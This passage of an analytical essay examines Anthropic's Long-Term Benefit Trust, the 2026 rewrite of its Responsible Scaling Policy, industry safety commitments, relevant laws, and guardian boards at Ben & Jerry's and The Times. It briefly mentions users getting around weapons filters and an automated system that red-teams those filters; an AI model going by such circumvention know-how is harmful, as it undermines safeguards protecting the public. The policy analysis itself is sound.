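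Investors seem to have cared less about governance than one might expect. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, and few of them asked about it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic had warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. They may have accepted that risk or disbelieved the warning.

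The founders' control is meant to end once most of them have left. The Class F share then disappears, and the board divides into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms. Ordinary shareholders would gain the founders' votes, but they would need several years to replace even the directors they are entitled to elect. The trust would keep its own seats. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he also thinks the founders will remain in charge until well after Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If he is right about the timing, the trust will reach its full power after the decisions Anthropic created it for.

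Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone else might come to hold the trust's share. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions and balance interests, even if the new holder had no such duty. However, nobody independent would be choosing the directors.

### Who could disband the trust?

Anthropic built the trust so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described these "failsafe" provisions and said the required supermajority would increase over time. The trustees could also agree on changes with the stockholders or, until the trust could elect most of the board, with the directors.

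Press coverage puts the override threshold at 85% of the voting power. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an online reference entry that an AI model checked against its source, confirms that figure from November 2025 onward. The threshold was 75% before then. The count excludes non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own share.

But the later rule also had an alternative to the 85% vote. A second entry in Longterm Wiki shows that the earlier rule required either 75% of the votes or separate majorities involving the founders' shares and the preferred shares. If the later alternative was similar, the founders and the main investors could together have changed the trust with much less than 85% of all votes.

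These figures are in the charter, which is public. AI Lab Watch found that changing the trust's rights in the charter also required the votes of 75% of the directors. With three of five directors, the trust's appointees could easily have blocked such a change. On a board of seven, 75% means six directors, so two opponents could block a change if Anthropic kept the rule.

When loops read the charter as amended in September 2026, it contained no way for shareholders to override the trust without its consent. Any such power must therefore be in the trust agreement, which governs the trust itself and which Anthropic had not published. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the charter and the trust agreement had the same amendment procedures, so 85% is a reasonable guess for the trust agreement too, but Anthropic may have changed the terms since.

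As of October, the public also did not know whether the agreement contained further rules about choosing trustees. The trust appears to be party to a separate voting agreement, likewise unpublished, that might limit whom it can appoint as a director. Without seeing these terms, outsiders cannot tell whether the trust is free to choose directors or has promised to appoint only people acceptable to management.

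Even with these gaps, it is clear that the listing moved power from investors to insiders:

| Decision | Just before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the trust's seats | Trust alone, for four of seven | Trust alone for three; the nominating committee must consent to a fourth |
| Fill the other three seats | Common shareholders for two, preferred shareholders for one | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
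| Change or disband the trust against its will | A very large majority of stockholders, 85% by one route | Founders and employees, if they act together |

Before the listing, any group with slightly more than 15% of the eligible votes could block an override by the 85% route. The founders and their staff may well have had enough votes to stop investors from using it.

The last row of the post-listing table relies on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on certain special matters. An employee's voting power depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. The employees who have pledged the most therefore have the most say over the trust, and they should be less tempted than outside investors to get rid of it for money.

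This protects better against Wall Street than the old override did, but less well against the founders, who used to need the support of investors with different interests and now need only their employees' support. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how strongly employees may side with a chief executive against a board.

### What the trustees have done

Apart from choosing directors, the trust's formal rights are mainly rights to be notified before Anthropic takes certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The earlier charter gave the trust five calendar days to intervene in a transfer of at least half the voting power. That is a short time for five people with other jobs to understand a deal and agree on a response, although directors they had appointed would probably have heard of it sooner.

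The trustees also reportedly receive advance notice of new models, and they reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos, one of its most capable models. A limited release means fewer customers, at least for a while, so this is the closest thing to evidence that the trust has affected a costly decision. But management made the decision, and it might have limited the release without the trustees' encouragement.

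Encouragement is also a form of inside influence. The trustees had no power to stop Mythos, so they depended on executives who were willing to listen, as Hassabis does at Google. Their right to appoint directors may have made the executives listen more carefully. But unlike OpenAI's safety committee, Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade or replace directors before anyone had to obey them.

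### Is the trust powerless?

AI Lab Watch's other post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argues that Anthropic has never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The charter weakened this argument somewhat, because its thresholds turned out to be high. The complaint about secrecy has held up better. A company that wants credit for binding itself should let people read the terms, particularly those that allow it to back out.

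Anthropic's defence is that nobody had tried such a trust before. It called the trust an experiment, wrote that designers rarely get something like this right on the first try, and declined to recommend it to others yet. Research on constitutions partly supports this defence, since constitutions tend to last longer when people can amend them. But it also matters who amends them and when. Anthropic planned to make changes harder as its technology became more powerful, and the required supermajority did rise from 75% to 85%. Yet the trust lost sole control of its fourth seat in 2026, when Anthropic's models were far more capable than in 2023 and the founders stood to gain from the change.

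According to Fortune's (2026) summary of their paper, Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI because a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust. Guardians who know they can lose their position have a reason to avoid reckless decisions, such as one that would destroy the company without making anyone safer. The threshold for termination has to be high, or the guardians will avoid every decision that costs money.

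That argument assumes investors hold the power to terminate. If founders and employees now hold it, the trustees have less reason to worry about shareholders' losses and more reason to stay on good terms with management. They might hesitate to oppose a launch that the founders and most of the staff wanted, even if investors were indifferent to it. Such trustees would be of little use if the founders had changed their minds about safety or misjudged a danger, which is the situation that justifies having a trust.

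Anthropic has in effect combined the two approaches that Hassabis treats as alternatives. For now, people whom the company trusts hold most of the power, but a structure agreed in advance limits them and is due to outlast them. The trust is weak when the founders are united but could be decisive if they split. Its three directors cannot outvote the other four, but they need only one more vote for a majority. If the founders disagreed about a release, four of them and the trust could together change most of the board, including the seats that protect the chief executive.

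## Do AI companies keep the safety policies they write for themselves?

Anthropic's trustees have less say over its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, than over its board. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees, who can object to changes but cannot block them. Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

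A company can break its own safety policy, or change it before it becomes burdensome to follow. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic has often changed its policy but seldom broken it.

### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy required particular safeguards if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as give real help to someone making a biological weapon. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. It grouped them into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, first activated in May 2025, includes security against theft of the model and filters that stop it from helping with chemical or biological weapons. Many people took ASL-4 to require protection against state-backed hackers, though Anthropic never defined it clearly.

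As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's promise always had an escape clause, which grew broader over time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research centre GovAI. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. A competitor's carelessness could therefore release Anthropic from its promise, and with many competitors, at least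 one would probably be careless by the time the promise became hard to keep.

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits to several small breaches in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, ran others without some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain did not design its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required. It judged the risk minimal in every case. No outsider would have known about the three days, so the admission deserves some credit. But Anthropic responded to the late tests by doubling the permitted interval between rounds to six months, and to the missing margin by asking for rougher estimates instead.

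A change in May 2025 looks worse. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated employees stealing a model, and it activated ASL-3 later that month. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect that danger. This may well be right, but a policy does not bind a company tightly if the company can relax a standard just before it has to meet it.

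### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

| | Until February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a dangerous model aren't ready | Anthropic pauses, unless the escape clause applies | Management decides and publishes its reasons |
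| Safeguards for future models | Levels that Anthropic itself had to reach | Recommendations for the whole industry, plus Anthropic's own goals in a public roadmap |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Anthropic may do less if they do less | Anthropic will do more if they do more, or if it has a clear lead |
| Main public account of risk | Reports on particular models and their safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |

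The existing safeguards stayed in place, and Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its rivals do. But security strong enough to protect a model from state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic says it will delay its own work in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model powerful enough to automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risks, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Anthropic judges for itself whether either situation has arisen, and in a close race with secretive rivals it could honestly conclude that neither had.

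The rewrite also gave the trustees a say in approving some Risk Reports. Normally the chief executive and the responsible officer approve a report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This is the closest the trust has come to a veto over a model, though the board could remove this requirement in the next revision.

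### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped to devise this kind of policy in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, so he is not impartial. But he saw first-hand how the old policy worked, and he is specific about where it failed.

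Karnofsky first argues that a rule written early can commit a company to the wrong thing. The old policy heavily emphasized preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and Anthropic worked hard to limit how much data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it took effort away from duller improvements that would have protected the company against many more kinds of attack.

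Karnofsky also thinks that thresholds with onerous requirements distort the judgement of the people who decide whether a model has crossed them. Protecting models against state-backed thieves might have required pausing for years, so anyone at Anthropic who declared that threshold crossed would have greatly damaged the company, and he thinks the public would have gained little. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

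Those calls had become hard for Anthropic to make. On 10 February 2026 it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. It said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later its new policy abolished the threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so Opus 4.6 can't have been the original reason, but the change came just as Anthropic was running out of ways to show that its models were still below the threshold.

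Karnofsky does not expect clear evidence of danger to arrive in time to justify a pause, either. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its model helping someone build a weapon was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to persist at higher levels, and he thinks a company that paused alone under it would seem to be raising a false alarm while its rivals moved ahead.

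Karnofsky instead wants public targets that are ambitious but achievable. He suggests that a runner does better by trying for a personal record than for a world record. His main example is a success of the old policy. Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what its models answer, to stop people from tricking the models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritised this work largely because the policy required it. Other teams then had to run the classifiers in the live product, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and get partner companies to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes that without a stated company goal, some teams would have cared and others wouldn't, and the defences would have been weak. He isn't sure that the result was worth all the effort.

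This is good evidence that a published policy can change what a company does. It is weaker evidence that the new version will, because Anthropic met the target under the old one, when missing it officially meant a pause. Karnofsky thinks the main incentive was the prospect of embarrassment and annoyed managers. He may be right, but a single case can't separate that incentive from the threat of a pause.

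### Who had relied on the promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to be open about the change but that it still broke promises. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects reactions from people who had trusted the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, wrote that the company and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to hard regulation.

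Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted it couldn't have read the policy. He now says he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. His words can be read that way, but a commitment to pause is worth much less to anyone deciding whether to work there if the company can drop it whenever it is about to apply.

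Drake Thomas, another employee, supports the new version but concedes that Anthropic and many of its staff, himself included, had made the early commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He also says that staff could read discussions of something like the new approach as early as January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic was still publishing a policy that began with "public commitment". The discussions didn't mean that Anthropic had decided on the change, but job applicants and legislators would have wanted to know about them.

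This is time inconsistency of the sort Kydland and Prescott described, because Anthropic had already gained recruits and goodwill from the promise by the time it saw what it would have to give up to keep it. A rule that a company drops when it would have to change its behavior never restrained the company much. Karnofsky replies that he had hoped these policies would push companies to improve their safeguards and give regulators something to copy, and that their purpose was never to make one company pause. He had mentioned escape clauses from the start, and even Habryka grants that he was more consistent about this than his colleagues.

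The two sides disagree less than the tone of the argument suggests. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and does not think Anthropic should have paused merely because of it. But he argues that someone who breaks a promise for good reasons should still be held accountable, or the next promise will mean nothing. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic should stop using the word "commitment" and speak of its intentions instead. In a second post, he calls the new policy a plan of action and thinks everything in it depends on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

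Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and then used the escape clause, or dropped the promise openly. They prefer the last, since promises that nobody intends to keep mislead people. But they point out that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release won't cause the same reaction.

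They also suggest binding promises that Anthropic could easily have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability. Karnofsky's argument has little force against these promises, because they don't depend on predicting which abilities will be dangerous, and the safety teams would get their staff without anyone having to declare that a threshold had been crossed.

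Flexibility also leaves a company free to do nothing. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the new policy forces a company to write a good Risk Report or roadmap. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports and shame the companies whose reports are poor. This could work on a company like Anthropic, which uses its reputation for safety to recruit, but a company with no such reputation would have little to lose.

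### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July. In April it clarified its threshold for automated AI research and let the trust demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May it redefined the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In July it changed the research threshold again, so that AI tools that only kept progress from slowing would not count. The same revision required Anthropic to give completely unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff. Some of these changes strengthened oversight and others weakened it, and Anthropic logged them all.

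The roadmap's early results are respectable. Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to become at least as good at finding ways around its own weapons filters as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system achieved this in October 2026. The target wasn't trivial, since the company had said beforehand that it was only moderately confident of success, but Anthropic itself judged whether the target had been met.

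The bigger test came on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this decision on what it expected from future models, not what it had seen in current ones. On 9 November, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

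The old policy had a similar threshold, AI R&D-5, and Karnofsky believed that reaching it would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. In February the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of getting there within two years, but it took less than nine months. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic dropped the requirement shortly before it would have applied. But the announcement also supports Karnofsky's prediction that a company would be more honest about crossing a line if crossing it did not automatically stop its work. Anthropic made its announcement early, on the basis of a forecast, and nine days before its shares began trading. Securities law may have encouraged this openness, because it punishes companies that mislead investors about important risks.

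Later that month Anthropic did slow down a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls pausing "infeasible and undesirable", but he lists voluntary steps. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also won't use any model that advances the frontier to improve later ones for 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the 14 days are so inadequate that he is almost speechless.

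Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit his error if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Six weeks probably doesn't meet that condition, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news, so investors don't seem to have thought the steps very expensive. No rule obliged Anthropic to take these steps. Its leaders chose to, under a policy that now leaves such decisions to them.

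AI companies have so far only partly kept a newer promise. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that in September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access at Anthropic, and that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By December, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the laboratories had let evaluators in but were withholding full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

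### How other companies have done

Researchers have tried to score how well the AI industry as a whole keeps its commitments. Their scores are at least a year old and mostly measure what companies publish.

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company's public conduct against it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero can mean that a company had good security but didn't disclose it, though outsiders still couldn't tell whether most of the companies had kept that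 commitment.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety policies by February 2025 that set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed, but Williams and Freund count only 12 with such policies in early 2026. Among the companies that did publish, xAI missed its own deadline for a final version by about three months. In August 2025 sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul promise because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

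The policies are less thorough than risk management in older dangerous industries. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI graded the twelve on 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or specified when they would stop development, and a policy that leaves these things out is easy to keep.

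The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much tighter control of AI, publishes a broader comparison, the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The grades involve a good deal of judgement, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite.

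Other companies also have escape clauses. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the danger. Google DeepMind had written in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

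Each clause is sensible by itself, since holding back a model adds little safety when an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But if every leading company may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them. Anthropic's present promise to match a rival's better safeguards, where it can do so at similar cost, at least tends to raise standards.

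### What the law adds

Three laws now turn parts of these policies into legal duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety policy. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and they can show compliance by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

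| Law | Start | What it punishes | Maximum penalty | May the company rewrite its policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | Failing to publish or follow the policy, misleading statements about it, unreported serious incidents | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes a material change and its reasons within 30 days |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, again with reasons |
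| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Breaches of the Act's duties on risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but signatories of the code must send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five working days |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion. A million dollars is about two hours of that revenue, while 3% of it is around $138 million. A company determined to release a dangerous model could treat the American fine as a business expense, though it might still fear bad publicity.

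All three let a company change its policy, so none would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause, but they do make it harder to drop a promise quietly. The European code goes further in one respect, because its signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable under criteria they set beforehand. This resembles the pause that Anthropic abandoned. A regulator can ask questions, but the company still writes the criteria.

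A company can also limit its legal exposure by writing a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy states that the company deals with California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complains that the SB 53 framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic keeps the documents apart because it wants its main policy to concentrate on the gravest risks rather than cover every legal obligation. The more ambitious promises are therefore in the document that California is less able to enforce, though the state might still act if Anthropic made misleading statements about them.

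Ambiguous wording can also let a company avoid a commitment. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own policy required for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the wording had been ambiguous, that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that this one could not. A company that writes a rule and is the first to interpret it will tend to resolve ambiguities in its own favour. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can at least contest the company's interpretation in court.

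California's November suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack leads with older laws rather than SB 53, perhaps because SB 53 provides mainly for fines and the state wants more than money.

The federal government may still displace the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress has been arguing about pre-emption, a federal law that would override the states' own. A draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in the autumn of 2026, would have overridden much state law, but by the end of November Amodei was arguing that federal rules should primarily set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

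## How have independent guardians fared in other companies?

Anthropic's trust is three years old, and the OpenAI Foundation has had its current powers for about a year. Some older companies, including an ice cream maker, three news organisations and a Danish brewery, have had independent guardians for decades. Their records show more about what happens when owners, markets and guardians change.

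Most critics expect mission guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all want profit. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much. A company can measure profit and pay its managers for it, but benefiting society is too open-ended to reward this way. If guardians also choose their own successors, nobody can replace them when they pursue the goal badly. They may then cost investors a great deal and also set back their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Their main example is Ben & Jerry's.

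### Ben & Jerry's before 2021

In 2000, the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker known for its progressive campaigns. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to a board of 11 on which it would fill only two seats. The other nine directors would choose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of the nine asked it to. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably thought would damage the brand.

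Unilever kept all other powers, which Hart calls residual control. The board had "only those powers and functions expressly granted to it", and Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran the staff and the budget.

For about twenty years, Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent directors settled their disagreements in private, though the directors sometimes considered suing. The directors say Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008 because they objected. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in the directors' current lawsuit, claims that they also resisted cheaper ingredients and kept out genetically modified ones. If their account is right, the board changed some costly decisions.

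### The dispute over sales in Israel

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The board had made the decision over Unilever's objections. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, also promised that the brand would stay in Israel under another arrangement, and the board publicly disowned that promise. Fried and Reiter point out that under Israeli law a company can't sell in Israel but refuse to sell in the settlements, so the board probably couldn't have ended sales in the settlements without leaving Israel too.

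At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz, who was buying shares in the company, urged its chief executive to end the boycott. In June 2022 Unilever bypassed the board and gave Zinger permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

The directors sued, arguing that the founders had insisted on explicit language in the merger agreement to protect the brand, Fortune (2022) reported. The court refused to stop the sales, according to TRENDS MENA's *Court denies Ben & Jerry’s effort to prevent sales in Israeli settlements*. The two sides settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, as long as Unilever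 had no reasonable objection to them.

The settlement led to another dispute. Unilever rejected the groups Mittal chose in 2023, and an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking more donations and censoring statements about Gaza. They later alleged that it had also censored criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring anyone.

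### How the new owner emptied the board

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum set a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's independent directors and counted years already served, which ended the terms of Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January only two directors were left, both linked to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

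The merger agreement protected directors against removal, but Magnum changed who was eligible to serve, which the directors consider a breach. Their filing quotes Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's former chief counsel, as saying of the original deal, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

The directors' legal position was weaker than their powers suggested. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that the independent directors have no right to sue on the company's behalf, though they may challenge the new eligibility rules and sue for missed payments in their own names. Castel acknowledged that the board's authority over the company was "in tension with" the limits on the directors' power to sue, as quoted in DairyReporter's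 *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026).

Five days later Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors with backgrounds in civil rights and social justice. Co-founder Ben Cohen thinks the company appointed them improperly, while the company says it followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch*, 2026). The company also plans to replace its charitable foundation. In June 2025 Unilever had stopped its payments of about $5 million a year to the foundation, saying that the trustees were resisting an audit, and the foundation joined the directors' lawsuit in March 2026 (Reuters, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, 2026).

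A spokesperson told Food Processing, for *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), that Ben & Jerry's had recently campaigned on immigration enforcement, refugees and voting rights, and had criticised the Trump administration over postal voting. But Magnum can now decide which campaigns are acceptable, which the 2000 agreement was supposed to prevent. Cohen and his co-founder, Jerry Greenfield, have been exploring a deal to make the company employee-owned. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*.

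### Too much power or too little?

Fried and Reiter count this as double trouble because Unilever's investors lost money and the licensee the board had tried to drop ended up with permanent rights. The loss to investors is hard to measure. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results that month, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite blamed rising commodity prices. Gioino gives a larger fall, $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but that period includes Unilever's unpopular bid for a consumer health business. The pension funds' sales, which clearly resulted from the boycott, came to almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's value.

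The board failed to end the sales, but it did get the almond contract, and Zinger lost the right to use the English name, so "the opposite of their mission" is a little strong. The bigger problem for Fried and Reiter is that they call the directors "fully insulated", yet the board failed because Unilever overrode it within a year, and Magnum pushed the directors out within five. Fried and Reiter reply that the term limit may turn out to be illegal, and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, behaved as if nobody could hold the directors to account.

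The two sides also disagreed about what the mission covered. Fried and Reiter think it was about sustainability, charity and ingredients, and they note that the company's articles describe it as "nonpartisan". The directors reply that Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on the Gulf War and gay rights long before the sale. The agreement allowed the mission to evolve if it stayed consistent with its history, so someone had to decide whether a change was consistent.

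Magnum now also accuses Mittal of favouring friends for board seats and steering about $350,000 of the foundation's money to a nonprofit she had founded, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. Her lawyer calls the allegations slander and part of a campaign to intimidate her. Mittal is suing Unilever for defamation, and *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a judge said in October he was unlikely to dismiss her claims. If Magnum is right about the money, that strengthens the case for letting somebody remove a guardian.

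Part of the argument holds up even without those accusations. The directors started a fight with Unilever, which controlled the money, the staff and the chief executive, and they seem to have had no plan for its response. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Guardians at an AI company could make the same mistake, as OpenAI's directors arguably did when they dismissed Altman.

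### How much can three companies show?

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians could override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count two of the three as failures. If these companies were a random sample from a large population of such companies, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 9% to 99%.

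The cases are also not a random sample. Fried and Reiter exclude companies without outside investors, such as Bosch and Patagonia, and companies whose guardians want profits, such as Hershey. That makes sense in a paper about conflict between guardians and investors, but it leaves only the companies where conflict was most likely. Whether an arrangement counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. In 2020, Ben & Jerry's would have counted as one, and its arrangement had already lasted about as long as a typical national constitution.

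Fried answers that a governance structure has to work for decades, under people its designers never met. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, nobody expected the Ben & Jerry's board to fight Unilever over sales in the West Bank. This is a good reason not to judge a structure by its first members, but it applies equally to executives. Fried discloses in the paper that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses.

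The list of three may be incomplete. Several news organisations have had guardians to protect editorial independence from the owner, and one gave its guardians the power to outvote every other shareholder.

### Promises to newspapers

Rupert Murdoch bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* of London in 1981. He already owned two large British papers, so he needed the government's consent, and ministers attached conditions. He could appoint or dismiss an editor only with the approval of a majority of the papers' independent national directors, and only the editor could give journalists instructions. The government could enforce these conditions, and breaching them was a criminal offence.

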